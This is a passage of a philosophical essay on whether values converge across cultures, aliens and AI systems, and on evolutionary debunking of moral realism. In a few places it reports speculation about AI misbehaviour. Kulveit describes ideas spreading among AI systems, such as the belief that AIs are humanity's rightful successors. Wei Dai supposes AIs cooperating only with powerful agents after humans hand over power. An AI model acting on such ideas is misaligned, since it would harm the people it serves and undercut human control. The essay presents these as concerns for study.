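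One reader pointed out that the prophecy did not wipe out its hosts, since there are now more than nine million Xhosa. The prophecy may have died out because the dead did not rise when promised. The reader also argued that most ideas can spread without the Xhosa, so by Kulveit's reasoning the world's ideas should have evolved to destroy them. Someone else replied that we should expect such ideas to spread regardless of what happens to the Xhosa, not to evolve to harm them. This seems right, but such ideas can still do plenty of damage. Settlers' beliefs about who deserved the land spread among settlers while the Xhosa lost their land.

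Kulveit worries that AI systems may now pass ideas to one another. Ideas that spread mainly among them could harm people without dying out, just as a virus that lives mainly in bats can kill every human it infects. He expects the most successful ideas to be ones that lead people to spend their resources on spreading them, such as the belief that AI systems are our rightful successors. This is a prediction, and he gives only a few small cases, such as AI search results that recommended glue on pizza because of an old joke.

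His argument partly explains why the values we inherited suit us fairly well. It doesn't imply that they are good, because a cruel idea can last for centuries as long as enough of the people who hold it survive. The limit he describes can also take a long time to work. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, lasted for more than two centuries by making converts and adopting orphans.

Kulveit also thinks democracy offers little protection, since the Xhosa would have voted to kill their cattle. But their belief included a prediction, which they could have tested on a small herd first. That kind of test would not work for a harmful value that rested on no false belief.

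## Would beings with a different origin reach the same values?

Even if all human cultures came to hold the same values, that might be only because humans are so alike. We all have the same kind of brain, a long childhood, and ancestors who had to live with other people. To learn whether reflection leads other minds to our values, we would have to compare ourselves with beings that share none of this, such as an alien whose ancestors hunted alone. Nobody has met any, so the arguments draw on what we know about human reflection, evolution and bargaining.

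### How likely is convergence beyond humans?

According to the convergent morality thesis, more than a tiny fraction of all possible minds would reach roughly the same values after ideal reflection, and we would reach those values too. The thesis is neutral on whether there are moral facts. The person who proposed it under this name thinks it is about 75% likely, up from 60% two years earlier, and warns that the figure could easily change.

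The case for the thesis starts from human experience. People who reflect often reach conclusions that their former selves would have found persuasive. Most of us give more weight to someone's moral opinion if she is clever, already knows our arguments and has thought about the question longer than we have. If we had to hand a stranger control of the universe, we might care more about whether he would try hard to work out what is right than about his current opinions. The proponent finds these intuitions stronger for morality than for taste, and concludes that what people want is less arbitrary than it might have been.

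One reader replied that this shows only that humans share some moral assumptions and some ways of arguing. Conformity might also explain it, but would not extend to a society we have never met. Trusting a stranger to reflect makes sense only if we expect him to start from concerns like ours. For example, few people would give control of the universe to the man who wants a few great people to rule, however long he promised to think first.

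If the thesis is true, good values may be easier to describe than they seem. "The first billion digits of π" is a short description of a very long number. Similarly, "what evolved social beings would value after careful reflection" might describe good values in a few words, although working out what they are could take an enormous amount of computation.

But beings can agree about much of morality and still want different things. A society that cares above all about making paperclips and one that cares above all about making staples would probably both forbid theft and try not to waste steel, because theft and waste would reduce how much they could make. Each society can derive these rules from its goal, but it can't derive the goal from anything else. An observer who saw only their laws might think they had the same morality.

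Human morality could work the same way, with "more humans" in place of "more paperclips". The proponent thinks much of it did develop this way, since many norms helped societies feed more people and win wars. But the proponent also thinks that people who reflect have largely stopped treating more humans as the goal. If so, the proponent sees three possible outcomes.

| Where reflection leads | Probability |
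|---|---|
| Each person ends up with significantly different values | 40% |
| Many humans converge, but we can't expect other beings to join them | 15% |
| Humans converge with at least some other kinds of beings | 45% |

The 45% in the table is well below the 75% for the whole thesis. The proponent suggests that minds might also converge by bargaining, but to make up the difference, bargaining would have to succeed in more than half of the cases where reflection fails (30 of the remaining 55 percentage points), which seems a lot to expect.

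### Is human-only convergence unlikely?

The proponent considers it least likely that only humans would converge on the same values through reflection, because that is the least simple outcome. If reflection leads minds in general to converge, or fails to, one pattern covers every mind. If only humans converge, there must be something special about how similar humans are to one another.

Humans may well start with more similar values than evolved minds in general, since humans are one species. Suppose that people's starting values differ by up to 1 unit, that those of evolved minds in general differ by up to D units, and that a group converges if its members all start within w units of each other. Nobody knows w, so suppose it is equally likely to lie between 0.1 and 1, between 1 and 10, and so on up to 10,000.

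| Range of evolved minds (D) | Not even humans converge | Only humans converge | All evolved minds converge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 100 | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Human-only convergence happens here whenever w is larger than the range of human values and smaller than the range of all evolved minds, with no special rule needed. The numbers are invented, but if humans are far more alike than minds in general, this outcome is fairly likely.

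Initial differences in values would matter less if reflection changed the concepts people use to state their values. *Science informed normativity* describes two extremes, in which very similar values end up far apart once people restate them in new terms, or very different values turn out to concern the same thing. For example, two sisters who care about souls may both come to believe that there are none. One decides that she really cared about consciousness and the other that she cared about life, so they now disagree about whether to cut down a forest. In the opposite case, one people honours oaths to its gods, another avoids bringing shame on its families, and both discover that they wanted to protect trust.

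The proponent also thinks that when we decide what to do, we should give little weight to the possibility that everyone diverges. If everyone does, even a future we had saved would probably be far from what we want, so less would be at stake. A reader answered that people could still get much of what they want by trading or by ending up on the winning side, and that a person's values after reflection would probably stay closer to her own culture's than to a stranger's. The reader also doubted that we can discount the possibility in this way, because whether minds converge is more like an unproved theorem than like tomorrow's weather, and it is unclear how to weigh the stakes under that kind of uncertainty. The proponent called this last objection a great point.

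### Can competition make beings kind?

Distantly related animals have often evolved similar solutions to the same problem. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately. The problem of living with others may also have only a few good solutions.

In a talk in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge made a case that beings with a different origin would reach the same values. He was responding to a fear, made famous by the writer Scott Alexander, that harsh competition destroys every value except the drive to win. On this view, anyone who spends time on friendship or music will eventually lose to someone who doesn't. Millidge points out that plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single kind has taken over. An organism has limited energy, so being good at one thing makes it worse at another, and when one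 species becomes common, others do well by evolving ways to counter it. Human kindness also came out of harsh competition, because people who formed groups could beat people who fought alone.

Millidge thinks many human drives serve purposes that other beings would share. Affection holds allies together, play and curiosity help animals learn, and anger deters cheating. Even envy is useful because it turns people against anyone who becomes too powerful. Societies then develop ideas they can teach, such as duty, justice and liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together. But he expects values like ours to evolve only under certain conditions.

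| Condition | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can stop any one member from dictating to the rest |
| Gains from working together | Beings with completely opposed aims have nothing to offer each other |
| Some risk of cheating | Many values exist to prevent it and would otherwise have no use |
| Memory and reputation | Someone who cheats today pays for it later |
| Good communication | Large groups can make plans and settle disputes |
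| Limited computing power | Following "don't steal" is easier than working out each time whether theft would pay |

The last condition is the most surprising, because it implies that greater intelligence, which should help beings reflect, could also remove one of their reasons for having values. A mind that could always work out whether it would gain from theft might still cooperate, perhaps forever. But Millidge thinks it would not have values as moral philosophers understand them, because it would always be calculating the best time to betray its partners.

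The condition about power may be the hardest to do without. Suppose a partnership brings someone c a day. If she betrays her partner, she makes a single extra gain of g and then gets a a day. If the chance of another day is always δ, she does at least as well by staying loyal when

g ≤ (c − a) × δ/(1 − δ)

For Ann and Bea, who help each other every morning, c is 2, a is 0 and g is 1, so loyalty is worthwhile if δ is at least 1/3. Now suppose Ann becomes strong enough to take 2.5 a day from Bea by force. The right-hand side is then negative, so loyalty is never worthwhile for Ann, however long the two expect to remain neighbours. A long memory and a good reputation no longer protect Bea, because Ann doesn't need her consent.

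### Is cooperation the same as friendship?

Some readers of the talk could easily imagine other beings cooperating but doubted that cooperation would preserve what people care about. One compared such beings to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements. That is useful, but a world containing only corporations would be dead.

Another reader distinguished between caring about a friend for her own sake and treating her well because doing so is useful. The second can become a habit over time, but people will drop it when it stops being useful. As a child, this reader had learned to ask parents for lifts, and stopped almost as soon as it no longer helped. Habits of cooperation might disappear just as fast.

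Competition can sometimes produce real friendship, because selection can act on what people want as well as on what they do. People who are fond of their friends will stand by them without checking whether it benefits them, and that may be why their friends trust them. Whether selection produces such fondness probably depends on how clever a species is when it starts living in groups, because members who can already calculate whom to help have less need to like one another.

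A further problem is how beings treat those weaker than themselves. One reader noted that human goodness developed among people of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is much less encouraging. Another argued that no natural force, whether competition or freedom from it, reliably produces goodness. In what appears to be his own reply, Millidge mostly agreed. He wrote that competition can produce goodness, and did in our case. He added that cooperation may be quite a large attractor, but that it need not include humans or match what we think of as good. He therefore has good reason to expect other civilisations to have something like contracts and police, but much less reason to expect them to be kind.

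### Is kindness an accident?

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human kindness depended on peculiarities of our ancestors' brains. Their example is someone who winces when a rock falls on another person's toe. Our ancestors needed to predict who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are too complicated to work out from scratch, but our ancestors had the same kind of brain as their rivals, so they could pretend to be a rival and notice what they themselves then thought and felt. The pretence was imperfect, and they felt some of the other person's pain themselves.

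Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story about affection. Our ancestors needed allies, mates and relatives before they were clever enough to reason explicitly about whom to help. Evolution gave them feelings instead, and these merged into general goodwill. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they formed large groups might instead know that one individual shares half their genes and another an eighth, and help each accordingly. A species that lived like ants, in huge colonies of close relatives, might never need feelings for outsiders.

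They write that they would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of the aliens we met cared about beings like us. They think kindness is even less likely to appear by itself in an AI, and they compare expecting it there to expecting a robot arm to be full of blood because human arms are.

Yudkowsky and Soares, like Millidge, trace human values partly to minds that could not calculate everything. They disagree with Millidge about how often other species would face the same problem and solve it in a similar way. They admit that their story about wincing is a guess. There may be other routes to kindness, just as an octopus's eye develops differently from ours but still forms an image. But kindness to strangers may be harder to evolve than an eye, because a species could do well for millions of years without caring about outsiders, while a hunter that can't see its prey soon goes hungry.

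They add that culture was also a matter of luck. The campaign against slavery owed much to the Christian belief that God made all human beings, and they doubt that every path a culture could have taken would have led people to care about everyone. But the Chinese philosopher Mozi taught impartial concern for all about four centuries before Christ, and Buddhists have long taught compassion for every creature that can suffer. So the idea of caring about everyone seems to have depended less on luck than its success in ending slavery did.

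All this is about the values a species starts with. The alien hunter also started out indifferent to the pain of strangers, and reflection changed her. But reflection needs an existing concern or motive to build on. Suppose another alien knows exactly how much a stranger's burn hurts and says, "I mind my own pain because it is mine." She has her facts right and has not contradicted herself, so more information may never change her mind. If she minds even one friend's pain, or dislikes making distinctions she can't justify, an argument for wider concern can start from that.

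A rare outcome can become common if people aim for it. Forethought points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers set out to build them. In the same way, kindness might be rare among possible minds but common among those who try to find out what is good. This gives us no reason to expect kindness from beings who are not trying to find that out.

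AI systems have no childhood and no ancestors who needed allies, but they learned from human writing, so they are weak evidence of whether beings with a separate origin would reach the same values. A contributor to *LLM alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (2026) thinks that current systems understand human values and reflect on themselves well enough that they are probably "in the right basin". Even if this is true, it doesn't show that they would have got there without learning from us.

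One participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* doubts that there is yet anything for minds to converge on. A natural abstraction is a concept that very different minds would all find useful, as they would probably all find numbers useful. The participant argues that neither humans nor language models have found such a concept of goodness, because it should help us decide which constitutions are better or what the law on abortion should be, and our moral ideas work only close to ordinary experience. This may just mean that the search is at an early stage, much as people counted sheep for thousands of years before anyone could say what a number is.

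### Could beings agree without ever meeting?

Bargaining, the other route to convergence, might work even between civilisations too far apart to exchange messages, provided each can work out how the other thinks. Suppose we care about animals and a distant civilisation cares about paperclips. We might make some paperclips because we expect beings who reason as we do to look after some animals. This is called acausal trade, because neither side's action causes the other's.

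In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that a civilisation should ask what norms a whole society of distant civilisations would accept, rather than look for individual trading partners. He thinks moral philosophers have been doing something roughly like this for a long time, although many might not describe it that way.

There seems to be a circle here, because each civilisation will follow a norm only if it expects the others to, and they are all waiting in the same way. Critch answers with a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x be "everyone follows the norm", and write □x for "x can be proved". The lemma starts from the assumption that we can prove

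□(□x → x) → x

The part in brackets says that if there is a proof that everyone follows the norm, then everyone does. The assumption says that if this can be proved, everyone will follow the norm. We can then prove x itself:

1. x → (□x → x), because a true statement follows from anything.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because if x can be proved, so can whatever line 1 derives from it.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
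4. □(□x → x), because we have just proved line 3.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

Under the lemma, nobody has to think forever about what the others think she thinks. But the proof works for any x, so x could be "everyone in the club helps to rob outsiders" just as well as "everyone keeps promises". The lemma also doesn't show whether any real civilisation satisfies its assumption. A reviewer of *Acausal normalcy* accepted that distant civilisations might coordinate by reasoning about each other but doubted that they would use proofs, partly because searching for proofs takes far too long.

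Critch points to boundaries as a source of widely acceptable norms. A cell has a membrane, a person has skin, a family has a fence and a country has a border. Living things depend on such boundaries, so many kinds of beings should like the norm that others must ask before crossing them. They have much less reason to agree on a norm of copying each season's fashions. Under the boundary norm, aliens would have to get our consent before visiting Earth. Critch doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he notes that humans often treat each other badly too.

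The reviewer thought respect for boundaries was a plausible candidate for a value that beings with different origins would share, but far from a clear one. Most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we can't guess, and there would then be a norm against them that no human philosopher has considered. Beings with little to fear from others have less reason to respect anyone's boundaries. It is also unclear whose boundaries the norm would protect. Humans may not be advanced enough to qualify, or our treatment of animals may already have marked us as rule-breakers whose boundaries others need not respect.

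Critch's follow-up, *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), turns the question into a guessing game. Two friends who have to meet in a strange city without phones may both go to the main station, because each expects the other to think of it. In the moral version, very different intelligent beings all have to give the same answer to a moral question without talking to one another. If the question is whether stealing is good or bad, "bad" seems the obvious choice.

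One reader of *Schelling Goodness* objected that the answer depends on how we ask the question. A people who rob outsiders might agree that "bad" is the natural answer about stealing in general, but they would find the question odd because it lumps together stealing from one's own group and from outsiders. If asked about each separately, they might expect everyone to say that stealing from one's own group is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. People can also predict an answer without believing it, as an atheist can easily predict which day of the week a Christian town will treat as holy.

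### Is a bargain a kind of convergence?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that there may be a "cosmic host", a being or beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, gods, or whoever runs the simulation we live in, if we live in one. If its members agree on norms, we may have practical reasons to follow them, and perhaps moral ones. This argument requires the members to be rational, able to coordinate, and have stable preferences about what happens across the cosmos. Those preferences must also give us reasons to act, and we or our machines must be able to find out what they are. If each of these five conditions were 80% likely given the ones before it, there would be only a 33% chance that all five hold.

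Even if the host exists, obeying it need not mean sharing its values, just as handing a wallet to a mugger doesn't mean agreeing with him. A reader of the convergent morality thesis pointed out that fairer bargains need not mean shared values either, because beings strike bargains when they have failed to converge. The thesis's proponent was not sure that bargaining and convergence are so distinct, since beings who noticed a universal bargain might take it into account in their reflection. Similarly, children may start sharing toys to avoid trouble and end up wanting the others to have a turn.

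Often, though, a bargain doesn't change anyone's aims. One reader of Millidge's talk imagined a large mind that wants paperclips merging with a small one that wants staples, producing a mind that cares 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Both sides may be better off without either having persuaded the other.

Bargains can achieve far more when the parties already share some values. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people who each spend their resources on simulations of themselves get a value of 1. If they all agree to fund something that everyone values, each gets 1,000, because each benefits from what all the others spend. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples can't make a deal like this unless they find something they both want. Values may therefore have to converge before the most rewarding bargains are possible.

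Wei Dai, who asked whether there is a broad basin around human values, worries that after long reflection both humans and AI systems might conclude that they should value only their own good and cooperate only with agents strong enough to matter. If humans had handed over power by then, nobody would have a reason to cooperate with them. He also finds it plausible that reflective people would end up wanting wireheading, which could mean direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres or a virtual world full of artificial friends.

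The person he was arguing with replied that selfishness isn't a coherent aim until someone wants something, and that people can want friendship and compassion for their own sake. This is a good reason to doubt that reflection must end in selfishness, but it doesn't rule out that result for beings who never had such feelings, or who have them only for one another.

If Wei Dai's fear came true, everyone would reach the same conclusion and, like any two egoists, still be rivals for the same resources.

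### Would good values survive competition?

Beings might also reach good values and then lose out to others who had not. In a talk in July 2025, Carlsmith distinguished two ways this could happen. One is an arms race in which both sides build more weapons than they want. Both would welcome a treaty if they could trust each other to keep it, and better technology may help with that. The other is a rival who likes building weapons, which is much harder to deal with.

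Carlsmith thinks good values may be a handicap. People who disagree often argue that good beings can copy whatever works. Someone who wants to make others happy can gather resources exactly as a paperclip maker would, and behave differently only when she uses them. But Carlsmith imagines "locusts", beings who want to grow and consume resources for its own sake. They might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Nobody who had another use for the galaxy would want to do that, and nobody could bargain the locusts out of it, because burning galaxies is what they want. Good beings may also be slower because they refuse to lie, stop to reflect, or protect the weak.

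How much a small disadvantage matters depends on whether it compounds. Suppose good beings and locusts start with equal resources, and the locusts' resources grow at a rate one percentage point higher. After t periods, the good beings' share of the total is

1/(1 + e^(0.01t))

The good beings' share is 27% after 100 periods and less than 1% after 500. But if the two instead expand towards each other through empty space, the locusts travel 1% faster, and each side can defend whatever it reaches, the good beings end up with 49.75% of the distance between them. One of Carlsmith's readers thinks it is about 80% likely that defence is easier than attack in space. Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident about this.

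He also doubts that a world of locusts would necessarily be worthless. They would need to be intelligent enough to build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that can think about itself is conscious. Still, he thinks the best futures would require limits on this sort of competition, and he worries that whoever enforced the limits might become a tyrant or stop all further growth and learning.

Competition would also make it harder to interpret any agreement we found. If every advanced civilisation held similar values, reflection might have led them all to those values, or they might descend from a few civilisations that had overrun the rest.

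### Which values might other beings share?

The arguments give much more support to convergence on some parts of morality than on others.

| Value | Why other beings might hold it | How far it would probably extend |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises and not stealing | Almost any aim is easier to achieve with reliable partners | To those who can punish a cheat or refuse to deal with her |
| Respecting boundaries | Living things depend on their own boundaries | To equals, and perhaps to others if there is a wider bargain |
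| Knowledge | Almost any aim requires it | Very widely as a means, much less widely as an end |
| Relieving suffering | Beings who feel pain usually mind their own | To others, if they start with some sympathy |
| Friendship for its own sake | Fondness can hold a group together without constant calculation | To members of the group, and sometimes beyond it |
| Human humour, music and romance | Few reasons apart from our own bodies and history | Probably only to beings much like us |

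Promise-keeping is the best candidate for a value that beings with a different origin would also reach. But if we found it among aliens, we could conclude little more than that they might be good trading partners while we were strong enough to be worth trading with.

The relief of suffering matters more to the convergence view. Beings who care about a few others could plausibly come to care about strangers, as the alien hunter did, because the arguments people use on one another could work on them too. For example, someone who nurses her sister's burn can notice that a stranger's burn hurts just as much. Such arguments seem unlikely to give aliens our sense of humor, but a good world could contain species that find different things funny.

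## Does the evolutionary origin of values discredit them?

A woman who nurses her sister's burn probably does so partly because her ancestors left more descendants when they looked after their relatives. This doesn't show that she is wrong to help. But if selection would have convinced her that she ought to help whether or not that was true, she may wonder how much her conviction counts as evidence. Philosophers call this challenge an evolutionary debunking argument.

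### What is the Darwinian dilemma?

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, directs the best-known argument of this kind at moral realists. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. According to realists, some claims about value are true whatever anyone's attitudes are.
3. Either selection's influence had nothing to do with those truths, or it led us towards them.
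4. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our values are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
5. If it led us towards them, our ancestors must have had more children because they grasped moral truths, which is a poor scientific explanation.

In support of the first step, Street points out that people nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay kindness. Creatures who thought a kindness called for revenge would have left few descendants. She thinks we inherit simple tendencies, such as a pull towards feeding our young, rather than moral opinions, but that these tendencies influence the opinions we form later. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel they should kill other men's babies, and the mothers might not resent it. Our considered moral views would presumably have been different too. Street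 admits that the details are speculative, and argues only about what follows if the outline is right.

She compares the realist in the fourth step to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. If selection pushed us towards answers to twenty separate yes-or-no moral questions without regard to the truth, the chance that we got at least fifteen right would be about 2%.

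A realist may reply that we can reflect on our values and correct the distortions that selection introduced. Street answers, as defenders of the origin view would, that reflection consists of testing some values against others. If selection distorted nearly all of our values, we can make them consistent without making them true.

Other realists say that selection led us towards the truth. Derek Parfit suggested that, just as cheetahs were selected for speed, humans may have been selected for their ability to respond to reasons. Street asks how this ability would have helped. An animal that notices a fire can avoid being burned, but a moral truth of the kind Parfit believed in cannot physically harm an animal that fails to notice it. A simpler explanation is that parents who thought they should look after their children did so, and more of those children survived. This explanation holds whether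 or not the parents were right. It also covers attitudes that many of us now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse, which selection could hardly have favoured because it was correct.

Some realists think moral facts are ordinary natural facts, which animals could notice the way they notice fires. Street replies that we would still need to know which natural facts are the moral ones, and selection has influenced our opinions about that too. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the idea that selection tracked moral truth and argues that the three main objections to it fail. But even if tracking is possible, a realist still needs a reason to think it happened.

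### What did Joyce add?

Richard Joyce's version depends on how we should respond when we learn where a belief came from. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt one of his examples. A man believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that somebody gave him a pill designed to make him believe it. His belief may be true (one species of baobab does come from Australia), but he would have held it even if it were false. Until he checks, he has no good reason to go on believing it.

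Joyce thinks evolution gave us a capacity for moral judgement because it helped our ancestors cooperate. He concludes that if this explains our moral beliefs without assuming that any of them are true, they are as unjustified as the belief about baobabs. Street draws a less drastic conclusion, that we can keep our moral truths if we stop supposing they are independent of us. The man with the pill can check his belief in a botany book, and much of the debate is about whether we can check moral beliefs in a similar way.

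### Can realists explain the match?

David Enoch, a realist who objected to idealising people's attitudes, thinks a third factor can explain why our values match the truth. His argument assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours creatures who value what helps them survive, such as food, healthy children and reliable friends. If survival is good, these things usually are too, so many of the creatures' values will be correct even though selection didn't favour them for being correct. Similarly, two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other if the same person set both.

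Enoch admits that this still relies on luck, since survival might not have been good, but he needs to be lucky only once. In the twenty-question example, if the answers all followed from whether survival is good, the chance of getting all twenty right would be 50%.

Critics object that the belief that survival is good is one of those in doubt. Enoch can answer that we also have to rely on our eyes when we study whether eyesight is reliable. But our eyes could have failed that test, since we might have discovered that light carries no information about distant objects. It is hard to see how any species could fail Enoch's test, because every species that selection has shaped, including the lion-like people, can assume that whatever selection favoured is good and then conclude that its own beliefs about value are accurate.

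Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid this problem by arguing that Street's dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about, whether or not pleasure is usually good. Roughly, if it is, selection has given us many true beliefs by making us enjoy things and think them good. If it isn't, so much of what we believe is false that we ought to be sceptics anyway. This shows that a realist's beliefs fit together, but it doesn't help someone who is unsure decide whether pleasure is good.

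William FitzPatrick and Parfit rely more on reasoning. Selection gave our ancestors a general intelligence that people later used for mathematics, though nobody thinks it favored them for being able to prove that there are infinitely many primes. We may have learned to reason about ethics in the same way. If so, evolution explains why we can think about right and wrong but not what we conclude.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. If three wolves entered a cave and two came out, an ancestor who thought the cave was empty might have been killed. Counting correctly was useful because it was correct, so mathematicians had a sound place to start. Street denies that our ancestors' values were useful because they were correct. FitzPatrick can fairly reply that Street must show that selection explains our considered moral beliefs, not just the feelings we began with. If a judge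 rules against her brother after weighing the evidence, her inherited love for him doesn't explain the ruling. But she still relied on a belief that people deserve equal treatment, and we can ask where that belief came from.

Another common reply, set out in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a handout for a philosophy seminar, is that the argument proves too much. If selection undermines realism about reasons for action, it should also undermine realism about reasons for belief. Yet it seems absurd that a fossil is evidence for an extinct animal only because of our attitudes. Street accepts that her argument probably extends this far. But she also relies on standards of evidence, for instance when she prefers the simpler explanation of parental love. She can say that we all accept these standards on reflection, and that this is enough for an argument between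 us. A realist who finds it obvious that evidence doesn't depend on attitudes will more likely conclude that her argument is flawed.

### How does the argument affect the two views?

Someone who thinks our attitudes make things good can accept everything biologists say about where those attitudes came from. On Street's view, a broken leg is bad because selection led us to mind broken bones, and we still mind them after reflection. She doesn't have to explain why evolved values would happen to match independent facts about what is good, because on her view nothing was good or bad before creatures began to value things.

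A drawback of this view is that it makes right and wrong contingent. If the lion-like people still approved of killing babies after reflecting as well as they could, it would be right for them. Fixing the word "good" to our own values gives us no independent standard by which theirs are mistaken, so Street does not count a theory that does this as realist.

An evolutionary origin also doesn't discredit loyalty to what is our own if that loyalty, like a mother's love for her daughter, involves no claim that it is correct. But some realists say it is a moral fact that everyone has special reason to favour their own. An evolutionary origin casts more doubt on this claim than on most, because selection would have led us to believe it whether or not it was true.

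The convergence view faces a different problem. If agreement after reflection is what makes something good, reflective beings can't all be wrong about what is good, but what they agree on may still depend on the values natural selection gave them to start with. If their agreement is only evidence of what is good, a defender has to show that it isn't just a result of the selection they share.

### When is agreement evidence?

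Suppose we are 50% sure that the answer to some moral question is yes, and then learn that two traditions both say yes. Each gives the right answer 70% of the time. If they reached their answers independently, the probability that they are right is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 84%

If both answers were copied from the same source, and that source is right 70% of the time, we learn nothing new from the second answer. We learn nothing from either answer if the source would have said yes regardless of the truth.

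| How the traditions reached their answers | Probability that "yes" is right |
|---|---|
| Two traditions, independently | 84% |
| Three traditions, independently | 93% |
| Two traditions, with a 50% chance that one copied the other | 75% |
| Any number of traditions, all copying one source that is right 70% of the time | 70% |
| Any number of traditions, all copying a source insensitive to the truth | 50% |

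Natural selection may be such a source. All human traditions descend from the same early humans, so if two of them agree that parents should put their own children first, the agreement of a hundred more would not strengthen the evidence. The alien hunter doesn't share our instincts, but any evolved creature that feels pain will probably dislike its own pain, so even she can't give fully independent evidence that pain is bad.

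The calculation also assumes that each tradition is right 70% of the time, and a debunker will ask how we know. We can't learn this from how often the traditions agree, because two independent traditions will agree on 58% of questions whether each is right 70% of the time or only 30%.

How much agreement between two traditions tells us also depends on which answer selection would have favoured. Suppose selection pushes people so strongly towards yes that each tradition has a 90% chance of saying yes if that is right and an 80% chance if it is wrong. When both say yes, our confidence in that answer rises only from 50% to 56%. If selection instead pushes towards no, so that the chances are 30% and 10%, the same agreement raises our confidence from 50% to 90%. So agreement is the strongest evidence when people reach it against their inherited inclinations, provided they didn't get it from one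 another and the truth makes some difference to what they conclude.

### Does impartial benevolence survive?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2012) think at least one moral belief goes against our inclinations in this way. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick found two principles equally hard to reject: that a person should pursue her own good, and that she should care as much about anyone else's good as about her own. He could not see how to choose between them when they conflicted. De Lazari-Radek and Singer propose to trust a moral belief if it seems self-evident after careful thought, other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and no process unconnected with the truth plausibly explains why people hold it. Natural selection easily explains why people look after themselves and their families, but it does not easily explain why anyone would think a stranger's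 good matters as much as her own, because someone who acted on that belief would often have left fewer descendants.

If they are right, the convergence view has something for reflection to converge on. The case for loyalty to our own species also looks weaker, at least when its defenders present that loyalty as a moral truth.

But a belief can be free of one evolved bias and keep another. Guy Kahane objected that impartial benevolence requires us to promote everyone's good without specifying what that good is. If we take it to be pleasure and relief from pain, we rely on attitudes that natural selection explains very well, since creatures that enjoyed being injured would have been less likely to survive. So we may only be extending an evolved liking for our own comfort to strangers.

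Singer could answer that anyone who has burned her hand knows from the experience itself that pain is bad. Street argues against this too. If a drug made a man with a broken leg enjoy the sensation in it, he would still have other reasons to let the leg heal, but it is hard to believe that the sensation would give him any reason to end it. If we say that the sensation would no longer be pain, because pain is something we mind, then pain's badness depends partly on our minding it.

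A realist can accept this. She need only say that when somebody minds a sensation, it is bad whatever the rest of us think about it. Impartial benevolence requires little more, only that we care about what a stranger minds even if we feel nothing for him. But she can't infer from the man's pain alone that *we* have a reason to relieve it. The failure of one evolutionary explanation for our belief that we have such a reason is some evidence for de Lazari-Radek and Singer's view, but culture may explain the belief instead. For instance, teaching that everyone matters may help a religion win converts from every people.

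### Is the spread of liberal values evidence for moral truth?

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, makes a similar argument about whole societies. By liberal values he means treating people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. He cites estimates that other people caused 10% to 30% of deaths in early and small-scale societies. In Europe, the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. By his count, there were no real democracies in 1800, and now about half of all countries are democratic. Every country has outlawed slavery.

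He then asks how someone who thinks our moral beliefs are biological adaptations could explain this. If liberal values have always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared much earlier. If they never did, selection can't explain why we have them, and realists can accept that it debunks the illiberal values of the past. If they have only recently begun to help, the change came far too fast for selection to explain, as when white Americans stopped defending segregation in the 1960s.

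Huemer argues that attitudes to slavery, torture, war and women's rights have all moved in a direction that fits one moral outlook, and that saying cultures change is not enough to explain this. He also rejects the suggestion that our genes make us liberal when we are rich and safe, because aristocrats were rich and safe for centuries and did most of the oppressing.

His own explanation is that some people are slightly better than others at seeing moral truths, though they seldom see far beyond their own culture. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but would not extend it to atheists. Such people also tend to argue well and have influence, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. On this account, the injustice of slavery helps explain its abolition without itself causing anything. If people's moral beliefs tend to become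 more accurate, and slavery is unjust, we could have predicted that people would turn against it.

*Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that rising wealth fits the record better. It also offers an answer to the point about aristocrats, because differences between rich and poor societies need not match differences between rich and poor people. Rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, even where rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. Similarly, a society could become more liberal as it grew richer, even if its richest members were never especially liberal. The post adds that convergence means opinions come to vary less, and that it is not obvious they vary less now than they did thousands of years ago, so values may have changed without converging.

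The trends are also less independent than Huemer's argument needs. In the table's terms, much of the world copied a few sources. Foreign pressure helped spread the bans on slavery, campaigners for women's votes borrowed arguments and tactics from the antislavery campaign, and newly independent countries copied constitutions from older ones.

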